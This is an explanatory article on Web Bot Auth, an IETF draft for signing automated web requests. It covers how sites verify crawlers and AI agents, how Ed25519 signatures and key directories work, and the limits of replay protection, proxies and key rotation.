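# Cryptographically signed agent traffic and the accountable operator

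## Why should an automated visitor sign its web requests?

Signed agent traffic is automated web traffic in which each request carries a cryptographic signature that a website can trace to a published key. An agent here is any software that makes web requests automatically, such as a search engine's crawler that visits pages on a schedule or an AI assistant that opens a page to answer someone's question. The operator is the organisation or person that runs the agent and holds its signing key. The most developed signing scheme is Web Bot Auth, a draft standard at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

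### What a website sees when a request arrives

A web request is a short text message. The first line names an action and a page, and the headers below it each give a name and a value. In a sample that Cloudflare published in May 2025, when it proposed signatures for bots, the first line begins with `GET /path/to/resource`, which asks for a page. The header `Host: www.example.com` names the site the client wants, and `User-Agent: Mozilla/5.0 Chrome/113.0.0 MyBotCrawler/1.1` describes the software making the request. The server also sees the IP address, the numerical network address the connection comes from, and sends its reply there.

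Cloudflare is a content-delivery network (CDN), a company whose servers relay and filter traffic for many websites, so it is the usual source for estimates of how much web traffic is automated. Its statistics service, Radar, draws on requests to what Cloudflare describes as millions of customer web properties. According to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which compiles the Radar data, bots made 35.49% of all requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.13% a year earlier.

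Tyson (2026), in *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments*, gives a much higher figure, 57.5% bots to 42.5% people, reporting a June 2026 announcement by Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince. That figure covers only requests for HTML, the text of the page itself (Hello Partner, *Bots have now surpassed human traffic online says Cloudflare CEO*, 2026). A person's browser also loads images, scripts and fonts for every page, which many crawlers skip, so the higher and lower figures are probably compatible. Neither measures the whole web, and both depend on how Cloudflare sorts bots from people. The bot share rose about two points on a single day in September in several unrelated countries, and TechnologyChecker suspects a change in classification.

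There is sometimes a person behind a bot request. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, IBM engineer Sandi Besen points out that one question to a research agent can set off about 20 searches.

### An impostor at the door

Suppose someone wants to copy an online shop's entire catalogue. The shop blocks unknown bots but admits Googlebot, Google's search crawler, because it wants to appear in search results. That person rents servers from Amazon's cloud and uses Googlebot's User-Agent header in their requests.

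If a shop checks only the User-Agent header, an impostor can get in by copying another client's value, since the header is free text. Centinel Analytica, which sells bot detection and so has some interest in the number, reports in *Is that request really Googlebot?* that on the median site in its data, one in seven requests calling itself Googlebot did not come from Google. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) looked for impostors in one institution's logs by comparing each bot's name with the network its requests came from. Google's cloud network accounted for 99.62% of the Googlebot traffic. The rest was spread thinly across other networks, up to 24 in all for some popular bots, and requests under the name of Google's image crawler came from Amazon. The researchers flagged 18 bots with possible impostors, but thought the true number of attempts might be higher because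 the institution already filtered out some fakes.

Honest operators also have trouble with the User-Agent header, because it is one line of text that does two jobs badly. Many of them run agents that drive an ordinary Chrome browser. They want sites to treat the agent as Chrome, so that pages display properly, but they also want to say who they are.

A more careful shop checks the IP address against the lists Google publishes for its crawlers. It rejects the copier, whose Amazon servers are not on them, so the copier moves to Google's cloud. One of Google's lists covers addresses from which Google Cloud customers' software fetches pages. Google gives the example of a site hosted there that retrieves news feeds for its visitors. A shop that admits every address on every Google list may therefore admit strangers who rent servers from Google, but it can still catch the copier if it checks visitors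 claiming to be Googlebot against the Googlebot list alone.

That remedy works because Google owns the addresses its crawler uses, but most operators rent theirs. In the same logs, 99.76% of the traffic from GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, came from Microsoft's network, where anybody can rent a server. An operator can publish the exact addresses it currently rents, but Meunier and Major (2026) observe in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, the current Web Bot Auth draft, that little ties such a list to the company actually using the machines. Dedicated addresses are expensive and may have a bad reputation from a previous owner. Cloudflare adds that several companies, or the many users of a privacy proxy, can share one address, and that addresses change as infrastructure does.

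The shop can also use the domain name system (DNS), the directory that turns names such as example.com into IP addresses. A reverse lookup turns an address into a name. It is weak on its own because whoever controls a block of addresses writes the reverse entries for it, so a copier with such a block could enter a Googlebot name. Google (2006) warned site owners about this and told them to add a second step. For the address 66.249.66.1, the reverse lookup returns crawl-66-249-66-1.googlebot.com. The site then looks up that name and checks whether it gets 66.249.66.1 back. The second lookup exposes the fake because the copier cannot edit the entries that turn googlebot.com names into addresses.

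Checking a visitor's address with reverse and forward DNS lookups is a good test, and Google still recommends it. But the test only finds the name attached to an address, and for a rented machine that is usually the hosting provider's name. Google's instructions accept names under googleusercontent.com as well as googlebot.com, and fetchers run by Google's cloud customers have googleusercontent.com names. An impostor on one of those machines could pass both lookups at a site that accepts any Google name. The method also takes some manual work by the CDN. Before Cloudflare accepted signatures, it asked operators who wanted recognition for address ranges or reverse DNS names and checked some of the details by hand, according to its *Message Signatures are now part of our Verified Bots Program* (2025).

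A shared secret would stop the copier, at least at first. Google gives the shop a long random password, Googlebot sends it in a header, and the shop checks that it matches. But Google would need a separate password for every site it crawls. If it reused one, any of those sites, or a copier who broke into the least secure one, could use it to pass as Googlebot elsewhere. Meunier and Major consider the method impractical beyond a few chosen partners.

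### What the confusion costs honest agents

Sites that cannot tell a real crawler from a fake one often refuse both. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) fetched pages from the 10,000 most popular sites as Chrome and again under other names, changing only the User-Agent text. Under the name ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI's assistant uses when it opens a page for someone, they got the same page as Chrome on 74% of sites, an altered page on 5% and a refusal on 21%. Refusal rates for the AI names they tried ranged from 18% to 28%, compared with 5.7% for an unknown bot name and 0.5% for Firefox.

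Then they sent a sample of 326 page addresses through a real fetcher run by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. It used the same name as their imitation but connected from an address on Anthropic's published list, and it received 77% of the pages that had refused the imitation. Most of those refusals therefore fell on clients that used the name but couldn't prove it was theirs. This is the best evidence available that proving its identity gets an agent access to more pages. It supports proof in general rather than signatures in particular, because the fetcher's credential was its address, and it covers only one company's fetcher. The study also found that most refusals disappear when an agent claims to be an ordinary browser, which gives an agent that cannot prove its name an incentive to lie.

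When a log entry shows an agent's name but no verification, the site owner cannot tell whether the visitor was an impostor or a genuine agent that the content delivery network had no means of confirming. Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026), in *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?*, studied four weeks of logs from glasp.co, a site of video summaries behind Cloudflare. They counted an assistant's visit only if Cloudflare had verified it, and no request under the name Perplexity-User met that condition.

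### Keys, signatures and domain names

Signing replaces the shared password with a pair of keys, which are two long numbers that a program generates together. The operator keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Nobody has a practical way to work out the private key from the public one.

A digital signature is a number that a program computes from a message and a private key. Anyone with the message, the signature and the matching public key can check that the signature fits the message. If somebody alters a signed part of the message, the check fails. Without the private key, nobody can compute a new signature that passes.

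A website still needs to know whose public key it is, so Web Bot Auth links the key to a domain name. Whoever registers a name such as example.com controls which server answers there, and an encrypted web connection lets a visitor confirm that it has reached a server entitled to use that name. An operator can therefore publish its public keys in a file on its own domain, sign its agent's requests, and include the file's address in each one.

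The copier can copy Googlebot's User-Agent and point to a key file on Google's domain, but it cannot produce a signature that matches a key in that file. Moving from Amazon's cloud to Google's doesn't help, because the check ignores the IP address. Breaking into another shop wouldn't give it the private key, since shops hold only the public one. Capturing a real signed request and resending it can still work for a limited time. The operator can use one key pair at every site, from any server, without arranging anything in advance. Meunier and Major make it a design constraint that the two sides need no earlier relationship.

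### Why the standards body took this up

The charter of the Web Bot Auth working group, announced in IETF's *WG Action* (2025), lists three reasons why automated clients might authenticate themselves. The first is to let sites manage their resources and control access. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) describes how the Community Science Institute, a small organisation that publishes water-quality data for New York State, struggled to do this. The institute estimated that AI bots and crawlers made up 80–95% of its traffic, and the load slowed the site for people. Limiting requests from each address did not help, because the bots used so many addresses that each one stayed under the limit. Signatures let a site set one limit per operator, however many addresses the operator uses. This works only for operators who choose to sign, and there is no reason to think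 the operators of these bots would have.

The charter's second reason is protection against impersonation, which costs the shop its catalogue and brings Google the complaints. The third is that a site may want to serve automated and human visitors differently. It might send an agent a stripped-down text version of a page or charge it for access.

### Three questions that people run together

"Bot verification" can refer to at least three different tasks, and much of the argument over signing comes from mixing them up.

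Bot-detection products try to identify automated visitors, whether or not those visitors cooperate. Chen and colleagues sort the clues into declared headers, the network address and its reputation, technical fingerprints of the browser and connection, and behaviour over time. The results are estimates, and the products flag harmless visitors too. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) reports that four browser configurations of the kind researchers use were blocked on 7–15% of 10,000 websites, and that bot detection caused 82% of the blocking. Signing does little to improve this detection. The IETF charter excludes techniques for telling non-participating bots from people, and Meunier and Major insist that a site learns nothing from a missing signature, since most requests, human and automated, have none.

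Signing requests helps a site identify which operator runs an automated visitor. By checking the signature, the site can connect today's request with last week's from the same source and distinguish both from an imitation. The signature establishes only the web address where the matching key is published. The site needs other evidence to connect that address to a named company and to decide whether the company deserves admission.

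The operator may be only one of several parties who could be responsible for what an agent does. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes a user who tells an AI agent to book the best round-trip flight to New York. The agent may work through a remote browser hosted by a company such as Browserbase, which had no part in choosing the flight. If the host signs the request, the airline can recognise the host but does not learn who the traveller is or whether the traveller approved the fare. The working group has placed authentication of end users outside its scope. Contracts and law determine whether the host, the agent's developer or the traveller must pay for a wrong booking.

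## How is a request signed and checked?

The working group took its signing method from *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024), an existing standard that the IETF published as RFC 9421. The standard describes a general way to sign parts of a web message. Web Bot Auth narrows it for bots by specifying which parts of a request an agent must sign and which details must come with the signature. It also adds a header that leads to the agent's public keys. The current draft dates from 1 September 2026, and the working group may still change it.

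Backman and colleagues let the signer choose which parts of a request to sign, called components, and give strict rules for writing them out as a short text, the signature base. The signer computes the signature from this text but doesn't send the text itself. The verifier rebuilds the text from the request that arrived and checks the signature against it. If the chosen parts arrive intact, the check passes. Signing the whole request byte for byte would work poorly, because requests often pass through relays that may add headers or change the spacing. The rules of the web allow these harmless changes, but any one of them would make the signature fail.

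RFC 9421 also permits codes made with a shared secret in place of signatures, but Meunier and Major forbid them for bots. With a shared secret, the site could have produced the code itself, so its logs could not prove to an outsider what the operator had sent.

### The three headers

A signed request carries three extra headers:

- `Signature-Agent` contains the web address where the site can find the operator's public keys.
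- `Signature-Input` lists the components that the signature covers, followed by some details about the signature, its parameters.
- `Signature` contains the signature itself.

The agent must sign either `@authority`, the name of the site it is contacting, or `@target-uri`, the full address of the page. It must also sign its own entry in `Signature-Agent`, so that nobody can later swap in a different key address. It may sign other headers too, such as one giving the purpose of the request.

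Each signature must include four parameters. `created` is when the request was signed and `expires` is when the signature lapses, both in seconds since the start of 1970. `keyid` is a hash of the public key, used to find the right key when an operator publishes several. `tag` is always `web-bot-auth`, which distinguishes these signatures from any others in the same request, since RFC 9421 also has uses unrelated to bots.

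### One request from start to finish

Standards documents often include test vectors, which are worked examples programmers can use to check their software. Meunier and Major give a test vector for Ed25519, a widely used signature algorithm with 32-byte public keys and 64-byte signatures. In the example, an agent is about to send a request to example.com, and its operator publishes keys at signature-agent.test.

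The agent covers the bare minimum, the site's name and its own `Signature-Agent` entry, so the signature base has only three lines. The first is `"@authority": example.com`. The second is `"signature-agent";key="agent2": "https://signature-agent.test"`, where `agent2` is the label of the agent's entry in that header. The third repeats the list of components and adds the parameters (dots stand for the middle of two long values):

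```
"@signature-params": ("@authority" "signature-agent";key="agent2");created=1735689600;keyid="poqkLG...8r0U";alg="ed25519";expires=4889289600;nonce="n9p433...auiA==";tag="web-bot-auth"
```

The `created` timestamp is midnight UTC on 1 January 2025. The algorithm name, `alg`, and the random value, `nonce`, are optional. The signature covers this third line, so extending the expiry or removing a component from the list invalidates it.

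The agent then signs the three lines with Ed25519. The algorithm uses points on a fixed curve, where any two points add up to a third. Adding a copies of a known base point B gives a point A = aB, and there is no known practical way to recover a from A when a is very large. The number a comes from the private key, and A is the public key. To sign a text M, the agent derives a secret number r from M and its private key and computes R = rB. It hashes R, A and M into a number h, then computes S = r + ha, modulo a fixed large prime. The signature is the pair (R, S).

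The verifier knows everything except r and a. It computes h and checks that SB = R + hA, which holds for a genuine signature because SB = rB + haB. If even one character of M has changed, h changes too and the two sides no longer match.

In the test vector, R and S together are 88 characters of text, beginning `RdNFx5Bj`. The agent puts them in the `Signature` header under the label `sig2`. It copies the third line of the signature base into `Signature-Input` under the same label, leaving out the line's name. It then sends the request, with `Signature-Agent` containing `agent2="https://signature-agent.test"`.

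At the other end, the site or its CDN goes through these steps:

1. It reads the three headers. If it cannot make sense of them, it may reply with status code 400, "Bad Request".
2. It looks for a signature with the tag `web-bot-auth` and may ignore any others. It checks that the signature covers the required components and has not expired.
3. It takes the address from `Signature-Agent` and the fingerprint from `keyid`, and looks for that key among those it has already obtained from that address. If it has no such key, it may fetch the operator's key file.
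4. It rebuilds the three lines from the request as it arrived. If the request has gone to example.org instead, the first line now differs from the one the agent signed.
5. It runs the Ed25519 check with the public key.

The example has a small flaw. The draft's text requires the `Signature-Agent` entry to have the same label as the signature, so `agent2` should be `sig2`. Software that follows the text strictly could reject the draft's own test vector.

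A more serious problem is that a request built this way fails at Cloudflare. Cloudflare's documentation, dated 27 August 2026, still follows older drafts, in which `Signature-Agent` is an unlabelled address in quotation marks. Cloudflare rejects both the labelled form and the `key` parameter that form needs. In the September draft, Meunier and Major require signers to send the labelled form, and they permit but don't require verifiers to accept the old one. An operator therefore can't follow the September draft and pass Cloudflare's verification with the same request. It could send each site the form that works there, if it can tell which sites Cloudflare serves, but a standard should make that unnecessary.

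### What a stolen copy is good for

The test vector's signature expires on 8 December 2124, 36,500 days after its creation. Meunier and Major chose a distant date so that the example would keep working in software tests, and they warn against using it as a template. On a live site, anyone who obtained such a signature could keep using it until the operator withdrew the key. The key pair is also unfit for real use because RFC 9421 prints both the public and private keys, so verifiers should reject known test keys.

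Sending a captured signature again is called a replay. Suppose Googlebot signs its requests, and the copier from the earlier example, who wants an online shop's whole catalogue, obtains one of them. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the request in transit, so the copier would have to find it in a server log, on a relay or on the machine that sent it. (Meunier and Major advise sites to refuse signatures that arrive over an unencrypted connection.) If the signature covers only the shop's name, the copier can attach it to a request for any page in the catalogue, or to one that submits any data to the shop, and the check will pass each time. The signature is still much safer than a password that Googlebot sends everywhere, because the shop's name is part of the signed text and the check would fail at any other shop.

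An agent can narrow this by signing more of the request. Each row of this table assumes that the signature covers the site's name and the component in the first column.

| Component | What it pins down | What a copy can still do | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| `@method` | The action, such as fetching or submitting | Fetch any page, if the original was a fetch | Adds nothing about which page |
| `@path` | The page | Change the action, the content or the query string (the part of an address after a question mark) | Fails if a relay rewrites the path |
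| `@target-uri` | The full address, including the query string | Change the action or the content | Fails if a relay reorders the query string |
| `@query-param` | One named item in the query string | Change anything else | Cloudflare does not support it |
| `Content-Digest` | The content of the message, through a hash | Change the page or the action | Fails if anything alters the content on the way |

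Cloudflare suggests replacing `@query-param` with `@query`, which covers the whole query string. The agent has to send the hash in the last row as a header and also sign it. Meunier and Major decided not to require the hash, because most automated requests only fetch a page and have no content. To compute it, an agent uploading a large file would have to hold the whole file in memory instead of sending it piece by piece.

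If an agent signs the action, the full address and the content hash together, a copied signature can be used only to repeat the identical request. That hardly matters if the request is to view a page of shoes, but if it is an order, the shop might ship two pairs.

The draft makes all of these components optional, and agents differ in which ones they sign. Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* prints the headers of a real request from August 2025, sent by an OpenAI browsing agent called Operator. The request's signature covered the action, the path, the site's name and the key address. A sample that Cloudflare published for its own URL Scanner, a tool that inspects web pages, covers only the site's name and the key address.

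### A day, an hour or a minute

The other way to limit replay is to give signatures a short lifetime. Meunier and Major recommend no more than 24 hours. Cloudflare advises a much shorter lifetime, saying "a minute is often sufficient". Someone using a stolen signature to fetch two pages a second could fetch 172,800 pages in 24 hours, but only 120 in a minute.

The two figures are compatible because 24 hours is a maximum and a minute is a working value. A longer expiry can be useful because the signer's and verifier's clocks may disagree, or a request may wait in a queue before it leaves. Cloudflare lists a too-short expiry among the usual causes of failed checks, since the signature can expire before it arrives. The OpenAI request in Castle's example allowed an hour. Cloudflare's own samples also allow more time than it advises, with an hour in the documentation and just over three hours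 for URL Scanner.

For most agents, a signature that expires after a minute looks like a better default than one that lasts a day. Software does the signing, so making a new signature for each request takes the operator little effort, and web requests rarely take more than a few seconds to arrive. The longer lifetime mainly helps operators who want to reuse a signature, which Meunier and Major tell them not to do. They list "one static signature for many requests" among the practices to avoid, along with asking users to copy long-lived signatures into other companies' tools.

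Squirrelscan, a program that audits websites, already does something close to this. Its documentation page *Web Bot Auth* explains how a user can supply signed headers, which the program attaches to every page request of a crawl. This can work only if the signature doesn't cover the path and stays valid for the whole crawl. According to the page, Shopify, which hosts online shops, uses the scheme to let merchants authorise custom crawlers on their own shops. Anyone who finds those headers in a settings file can use them too, but the risk in Shopify's case is modest because the signature gives access only to the merchant's own shop.

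If signatures expire after a minute, someone who sees a single request can reuse its signature for at most a minute, but someone who can watch the agent's traffic continuously can take a newer one every minute. The only defenses against the second person are to make each signature valid for fewer requests or to check that it hasn't been used before.

### Accepting each signature only once

A nonce is a random value that a signer uses once. In the test vector it is 64 bytes long. If the verifier records the nonces it has seen, it can reject repeats, so a stolen signature fails once the original request has arrived. The nonce is part of the signed text, so a thief can't replace it.

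The verifier can delete a nonce once its signature has expired, so short-lived signatures keep the record small. At 1,000 signed requests a second, the verifier must store 60,000 nonces if signatures last one minute, or about 4 megabytes at 64 bytes each. If signatures last 24 hours, it must store 86.4 million nonces, or about 5.5 gigabytes, before any overhead.

Coordination between servers is the harder part. Meunier and Major point out that the verifier must look up the nonce and record it in one indivisible step, across every server that enforces the rule. Otherwise a thief could send copies of a signed request to two servers at once, and both would pass. A CDN answers requests in many cities so that pages load quickly, but a shared record would make each server wait for the others. The verifier also has to limit what it stores, because an attacker with a valid key could flood the record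 with new nonces. If the record is unavailable, the verifier can still check signatures, but a valid signature is then no evidence that the request is new.

The draft therefore leaves the choice to verifiers. Cloudflare recommends including a nonce but does not check it or keep a database of the ones it has seen. A nonce currently gives no protection at Cloudflare, though a site behind Cloudflare could check nonces itself.

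A site can let visitors reuse a signature or nonce within limits set by its policy. If it sees one more often than that, it can reply with status 429, "Too Many Requests", and ask for a new signature. If a visitor sends no signature, the site can refuse the request with status 403 and ask for one, with or without a nonce, using an `Accept-Signature` header that lists what to sign.

Eden (2026), in *ActivityPub*, doubts that replay deserves this much trouble on Mastodon and similar social networks, whose servers exchange messages through the ActivityPub protocol. Eden runs a small server that sometimes receives messages sent months earlier. Eden tentatively thinks accepting them probably isn't worth worrying about, and invites readers to explain why that is wrong.

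For bots, the harm from a replayed signature depends on what the site uses signatures for. If a shop uses them only to count Googlebot's visits, a replay distorts some statistics. If the shop lets signed crawlers see pages it refuses to strangers, or crawl faster, a signature is worth stealing to replay. The operator whose signature was stolen also gets blamed for the extra traffic.

### Verified, invalid and unverified

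A check can end in three ways, and Meunier and Major ask verifiers to keep them apart:

- **Verified:** the signature matches and the key is good.
- **Invalid:** the verifier had what it needed and the check failed, for example because the signature doesn't match the request or has expired.
- **Unverified:** the verifier could not decide, for example because the operator's key file was out of reach or did not contain the key.

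A site may have to label a signature "unverified" because the operator's key server is down and the site has no stored copy of the keys. If sites treat "unverified" as "invalid" and block the agent, one server failure can lock an honest operator out of every site that lacks a copy. If they treat it as "verified", an impostor can get through by naming a key address that never responds. Meunier and Major recommend that a site treat the result as one clue among several and fall back on its older methods, such as IP addresses, DNS lookups and the visitor's reputation.

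An invalid signature doesn't prove that the visitor is an impostor, because a wrong clock or a relay that rewrites a signed header can also produce one. The site still has good reason to withhold whatever it reserves for verified agents.

Operators can test their signed requests on a public Cloudflare page. According to Cloudflare, the page returns status 200 if the key is known and the signature passes. It returns 401 if the request is well formed but the key is unknown, and it may also return 401 if the key is known but the signature fails. Everything else gets a 400. An operator who gets a 401 therefore can't tell from the code whether to register the key or repair the signing software.

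### What a proxy can break

Many sites sit behind a reverse proxy, a server that receives requests for the site and passes them on. A CDN is a large network of these. If the proxy changes any signed part of a request before the site checks the signature, the check fails. The proxy might replace the shop's public name with the name of an internal machine, shorten the path, or sort the query string to store fewer versions of a page. Cloudflare tells operators to sign a content hash only if nothing could alter the message before it reaches Cloudflare.

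A proxy may rename the label `sig2` in the test vector without breaking the signature, because that label does not appear in the three signed lines. It must not change `agent2`, which appears in the second line. This fits poorly with the rule that the two labels must match, because renaming only `sig2` creates a mismatch.

Meunier and Major describe two ways for a proxy to handle a signed request. It can leave the signed parts unchanged so that the site can check the signature, or it can check the signature itself and report the result to the site over a channel that both trust. With the second method, one set of stored keys serves many sites, and the sites need no signing software. But each site then has to trust the proxy's check, and if it ever needs to show a third party what an agent sent, the proxy's report is weaker evidence than the original signed request.

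A proxy also sees every signature before the site does. If a site uses several proxies, one could resend an agent's signature to another and pass as the agent. The draft advises against this, but if a proxy does it anyway, short lifetimes and narrow coverage limit the damage.

### What each request costs

The three headers in the test vector add about 450 bytes to the request, which is small compared with a typical web page. The nonce accounts for nearly 100 of those bytes. The draft also has a test vector for RSA, an older algorithm whose signature is four times as long, but Cloudflare accepts only Ed25519. With Ed25519, signing and checking each normally take well under a millisecond of processor time per request. The first request from an unfamiliar operator is slower because the verifier has to fetch the key file before it can check anything.

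These small overheads add up for a busy crawler, and header compression makes fresh signatures relatively inefficient. Newer versions of HTTP send a repeated header in full once per connection and then use a short reference to it. This helps an agent that reuses one signature, but an agent that signs every request afresh has to send the new values in full each time. Reusing a signature therefore has the least overhead, but it also makes signatures most worth stealing, and Meunier and Major say explicitly that the saving does not justify reuse.

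A site can also save work by using a session, in which it checks one signature and then gives the agent a token. The token is a random string that the agent sends with its later requests, much as a browser sends a cookie after its user logs in. Comparing two strings takes far less computation than checking a signature, and the token is shorter than the three headers. But a thief who gets the token can use it without the private key, so a site that issues a day-long token after checking a signature that expires in one minute loses the protection of the short expiry.

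Meunier and Major leave session design to others but set out what a safe session would need. The session token should expire no later than the signature that started the session and should grant access only to what that signature covered.

Those limits reduce the benefit quite a lot. With one-minute signatures, an agent that makes ten requests a second would need one signature check for every 600 requests, but an agent that visits twice an hour would save nothing. If the signature covers a single page, the token works only for that page, which doesn't help a crawler. For sessions to be useful, a site has to accept broader or longer-lasting signatures, which increase the exposure to theft.

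One possible fix is to tie the token to the agent's key. *OAuth Proof of Possession Tokens with HTTP Message Signatures* (Richer, Parecki, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for OAuth, a common system for giving software limited access to an account. The client signs its requests with the method of RFC 9421, and the token works only with the right key, so a stolen token is useless by itself. The proposal has no formal standing at the IETF. It would protect an agent's session against theft, but the agent would again have to sign its requests and the site would have to check them, which is the work the session was supposed to save.

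## How does a site find the right key, and what happens when a key is stolen?

The `Signature-Agent` address in a signed request leads to the operator's file of public keys, called a key directory. Meunier and Major give this file the same location on every domain, so an agent only has to name the domain. If the `Signature-Agent` header contains `https://signature-agent.test`, the verifier fetches this address:

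```
https://signature-agent.test/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory
```

An older web convention reserves paths that begin with `/.well-known/` for files with a standard purpose. A hosting service that lets customers put pages on its domain is supposed to prevent them from publishing under those paths.

### Reading a directory entry

The directory uses JSON, a text format made of names and values, and follows an existing layout for lists of keys called a JSON Web Key Set. Meunier and Major print a sample directory with a single key, which has these fields (dots stand for the middle of two long values):

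| Field | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `kty` | `OKP` | The key's general type, which includes Ed25519 keys |
| `crv` | `Ed25519` | The curve that the key belongs to |
| `x` | `JrQLj5...D0bs` | The public key itself, 32 bytes written as 43 characters |
| `kid` | `NFcWBs...MSjw` | The key's fingerprint |
| `use` | `sig` | The key is for signatures, not encryption |
| `nbf` | `1712793600` | Not valid before 11 April 2024 |
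| `exp` | `1715385600` | Expires on 11 May 2024, 30 days later |

The verifier picks the entry whose `kid` matches the `keyid` in the request. The `kid` is a fingerprint, a hash of `kty`, `crv` and `x`, so the verifier can recompute it instead of trusting the operator's label. The draft has a mistake here. Its sample key is the one in Meunier and Major's Ed25519 test vector, but its fingerprint differs from theirs, which begins `poqkLG`. The same three fields can't have two different hashes, so at least one of the fingerprints is wrong.

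The sample directory comes with the header `Cache-Control: max-age=86400`, which lets a verifier keep its copy for 24 hours before fetching the file again. This means the verifier doesn't have to fetch the file for every request, but it also keeps a stolen key useful for longer.

### Fetching a file at a stranger's request

Anyone can put any address in a header, so a verifier that fetches the address lets strangers choose where it connects. Someone could give the address of a machine inside the verifier's own network, and that machine may answer requests from the verifier that it would refuse from outside. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery. The address could also lead to a server that sends an enormous file, or sends a small one so slowly that it ties up the connection.

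Meunier and Major advise verifiers to refuse internal network addresses and to limit the file size, the number of keys and the fetch time. A verifier must also ignore redirects and accept only a reply with status 200. If many requests name the same new address at once, the verifier should fetch the file once for all of them. It can remember a failed fetch for up to five minutes instead of retrying for each request.

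An operator's bot protection may mistakenly block a verifier's request for the operator's keys, because that request is also automated. An operator that accepts only signed requests would require the verifier to prove its identity before it could get the keys. Meunier and Major tell operators to let ordinary fetches of the key directory through.

### Three kinds of key address

In the September draft, an agent can add a `type` to its `Signature-Agent` entry to tell the verifier what it will find at the address:

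- `directory` is the default. The entry contains only a domain, and the verifier adds the fixed path.
- `jwks_uri` means that the entry is the full address of a key set, such as `https://signature-agent.test/jwks.json`.
- `cimd` means that the entry is the address of an OAuth Client ID Metadata Document, a JSON file in which a piece of software describes itself to the services it wants access to. The file contains the keys or gives the address of a key set. An operator that already publishes one for OAuth can use it for signed requests as well.

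Only `directory` identifies a domain. Suppose a university gives each student a folder on its web server, and a student named Kim publishes keys at `university.example/kim/keys.json`. The encrypted connection proves that the university's server sent the file, but the university may not know what the file contains. Kim can't write to the reserved path, so any keys there come from whoever runs the domain. A site can still use Kim's address to recognise the same agent when it returns, but it can't treat the agent as the university's.

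The address is enough for most purposes. Meunier and Major review the uses the working group has discussed and find that the address alone lets a site set rate limits, block an agent or group its logs. A site needs the domain when it relies on something tied to a name. For example, it may match a crawler to its entry in robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid, or read signed statements about the request, which are only as trustworthy as the party making them.

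This part of the design appears to be changing. In *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, a companion proposal dated 27 October, Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026) describe a protocol in which the header always gives the address of a key set and verifiers ignore any entry with extra parameters such as `type`. They want to keep `cimd`, and note that the protocol would have to allow it. The September draft doesn't work this way, but Meunier is an author of both documents, so the next version may well drop the three types. A verifier could still recognize addresses that name a domain by the reserved path.

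### Changing keys without becoming a stranger

Operators should replace their keys periodically so that a key copied without their knowledge eventually stops working. If sites identified an agent by its key, each replacement would make the agent look new, and it would lose any access it had earned. Meunier and Major therefore use the address as the identifier. Sites tie their rules and logs to the address, which stays the same when the keys change.

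Suppose an operator whose directory allows 24 hours of caching wants to start signing with a new key on 11 May. It adds the new key to the directory by 10 May, so that every stored copy has the key when the first new signatures arrive. It removes the old key only after it has stopped signing with that key and the last of those signatures has expired. Sites that already recognised the agent continue to do so, and the operator does not have to contact any of them.

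Sometimes a verifier has a key that it can't link to an address, for example because someone passed the key along without proof of where it came from. The verifier can then use the key's fingerprint as the identifier. This works until the operator changes the key, because the verifier can't link the new fingerprint to the old one.

Rate limits don't work if an operator can easily invent new identifiers. An operator could add `?a=1` to the address of its key set for one request and `?a=2` for the next, and the server would return the same file both times. The verifier therefore drops everything from the question mark onwards before using the address as an identifier. An operator can still switch to a new address, and Meunier and Major don't try to prevent that. They designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them.

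### Why a verifier must not look up the key alone

The copier from the earlier example can exploit a verifier that stores its keys carelessly. The copier registers copier.example, publishes a directory there containing their own key, and sends the shop one properly signed request. The shop's verifier fetches the directory and stores the key. The copier then signs a second request with the same key, but puts Google's address in `Signature-Agent`.

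If the verifier searches its store by `keyid` alone, it finds the copier's key and the signature passes. It then reads the address in the header and records a visit from Googlebot. Signing the address doesn't prevent this, because the copier made the signature. Google can't notice the fraud or stop it, because the verifier never fetches Google's directory and changes there have no effect.

Meunier and Major prevent this by requiring verifiers to look up the address and the key together. The store holds the copier's key under copier.example and has no such key under Google's address. The verifier may fetch Google's directory to check, but it won't find the key there either, so it must not attribute the request to Google.

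The copier could also try the reverse and list Google's public key in the directory at copier.example. Jonathan Hoyland warned at the working group's November 2025 meeting that anyone can host anyone else's public key at their own address, according to minutes published by the IETF (2025). This doesn't let the copier pass as Googlebot, because the copier can't sign with Google's key and the signature on real Googlebot requests covers Google's address. It could still mislead a site that attaches information to keys. If the copier published Google's key beside a description of some other business, a site that looked up the description by key would apply it to Googlebot.

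A directory can carry signatures to rule out copied keys. For each key in the file, the server signs its reply with the matching private key. The signature covers the domain that the verifier asked and a hash of the file's contents. Someone who copies Google's keys to copier.example can't make a valid signature without the private keys, and can't reuse Google's signature because it names Google's domain. A valid signature therefore shows that someone who holds the private key agreed to the listing.

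The rules on these signatures have become looser. An earlier draft, the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures Directory* (2025), required clients to ignore any key that lacked one. The September draft makes them optional when the verifier fetches the directory itself, because the encrypted connection already shows which domain served the file. They are still required when a verifier gets the keys from someone else and wants to connect them to an address. In that case, the verifier must reject any signature that has expired or has a creation date in the future. Future dates are rejected because newer evidence replaces older evidence, so a signature dated next year would override every fetch until then.

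Singh, who works on software for hosting other people's directories, argues in *Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth* (2026) that many individuals and small organisations have no stable website on which to publish keys. A host could publish the directory while each customer kept its own private key, but without those keys the host can't sign the directory. Singh thinks it should never be able to, because a break-in at the host would then expose every customer. Singh had not seen any verifier enforce directory signatures by July 2026. Singh proposes a test at enrolment instead, in which the host sends a random value and the customer signs it together with the key's fingerprint, the directory's domain and the time.

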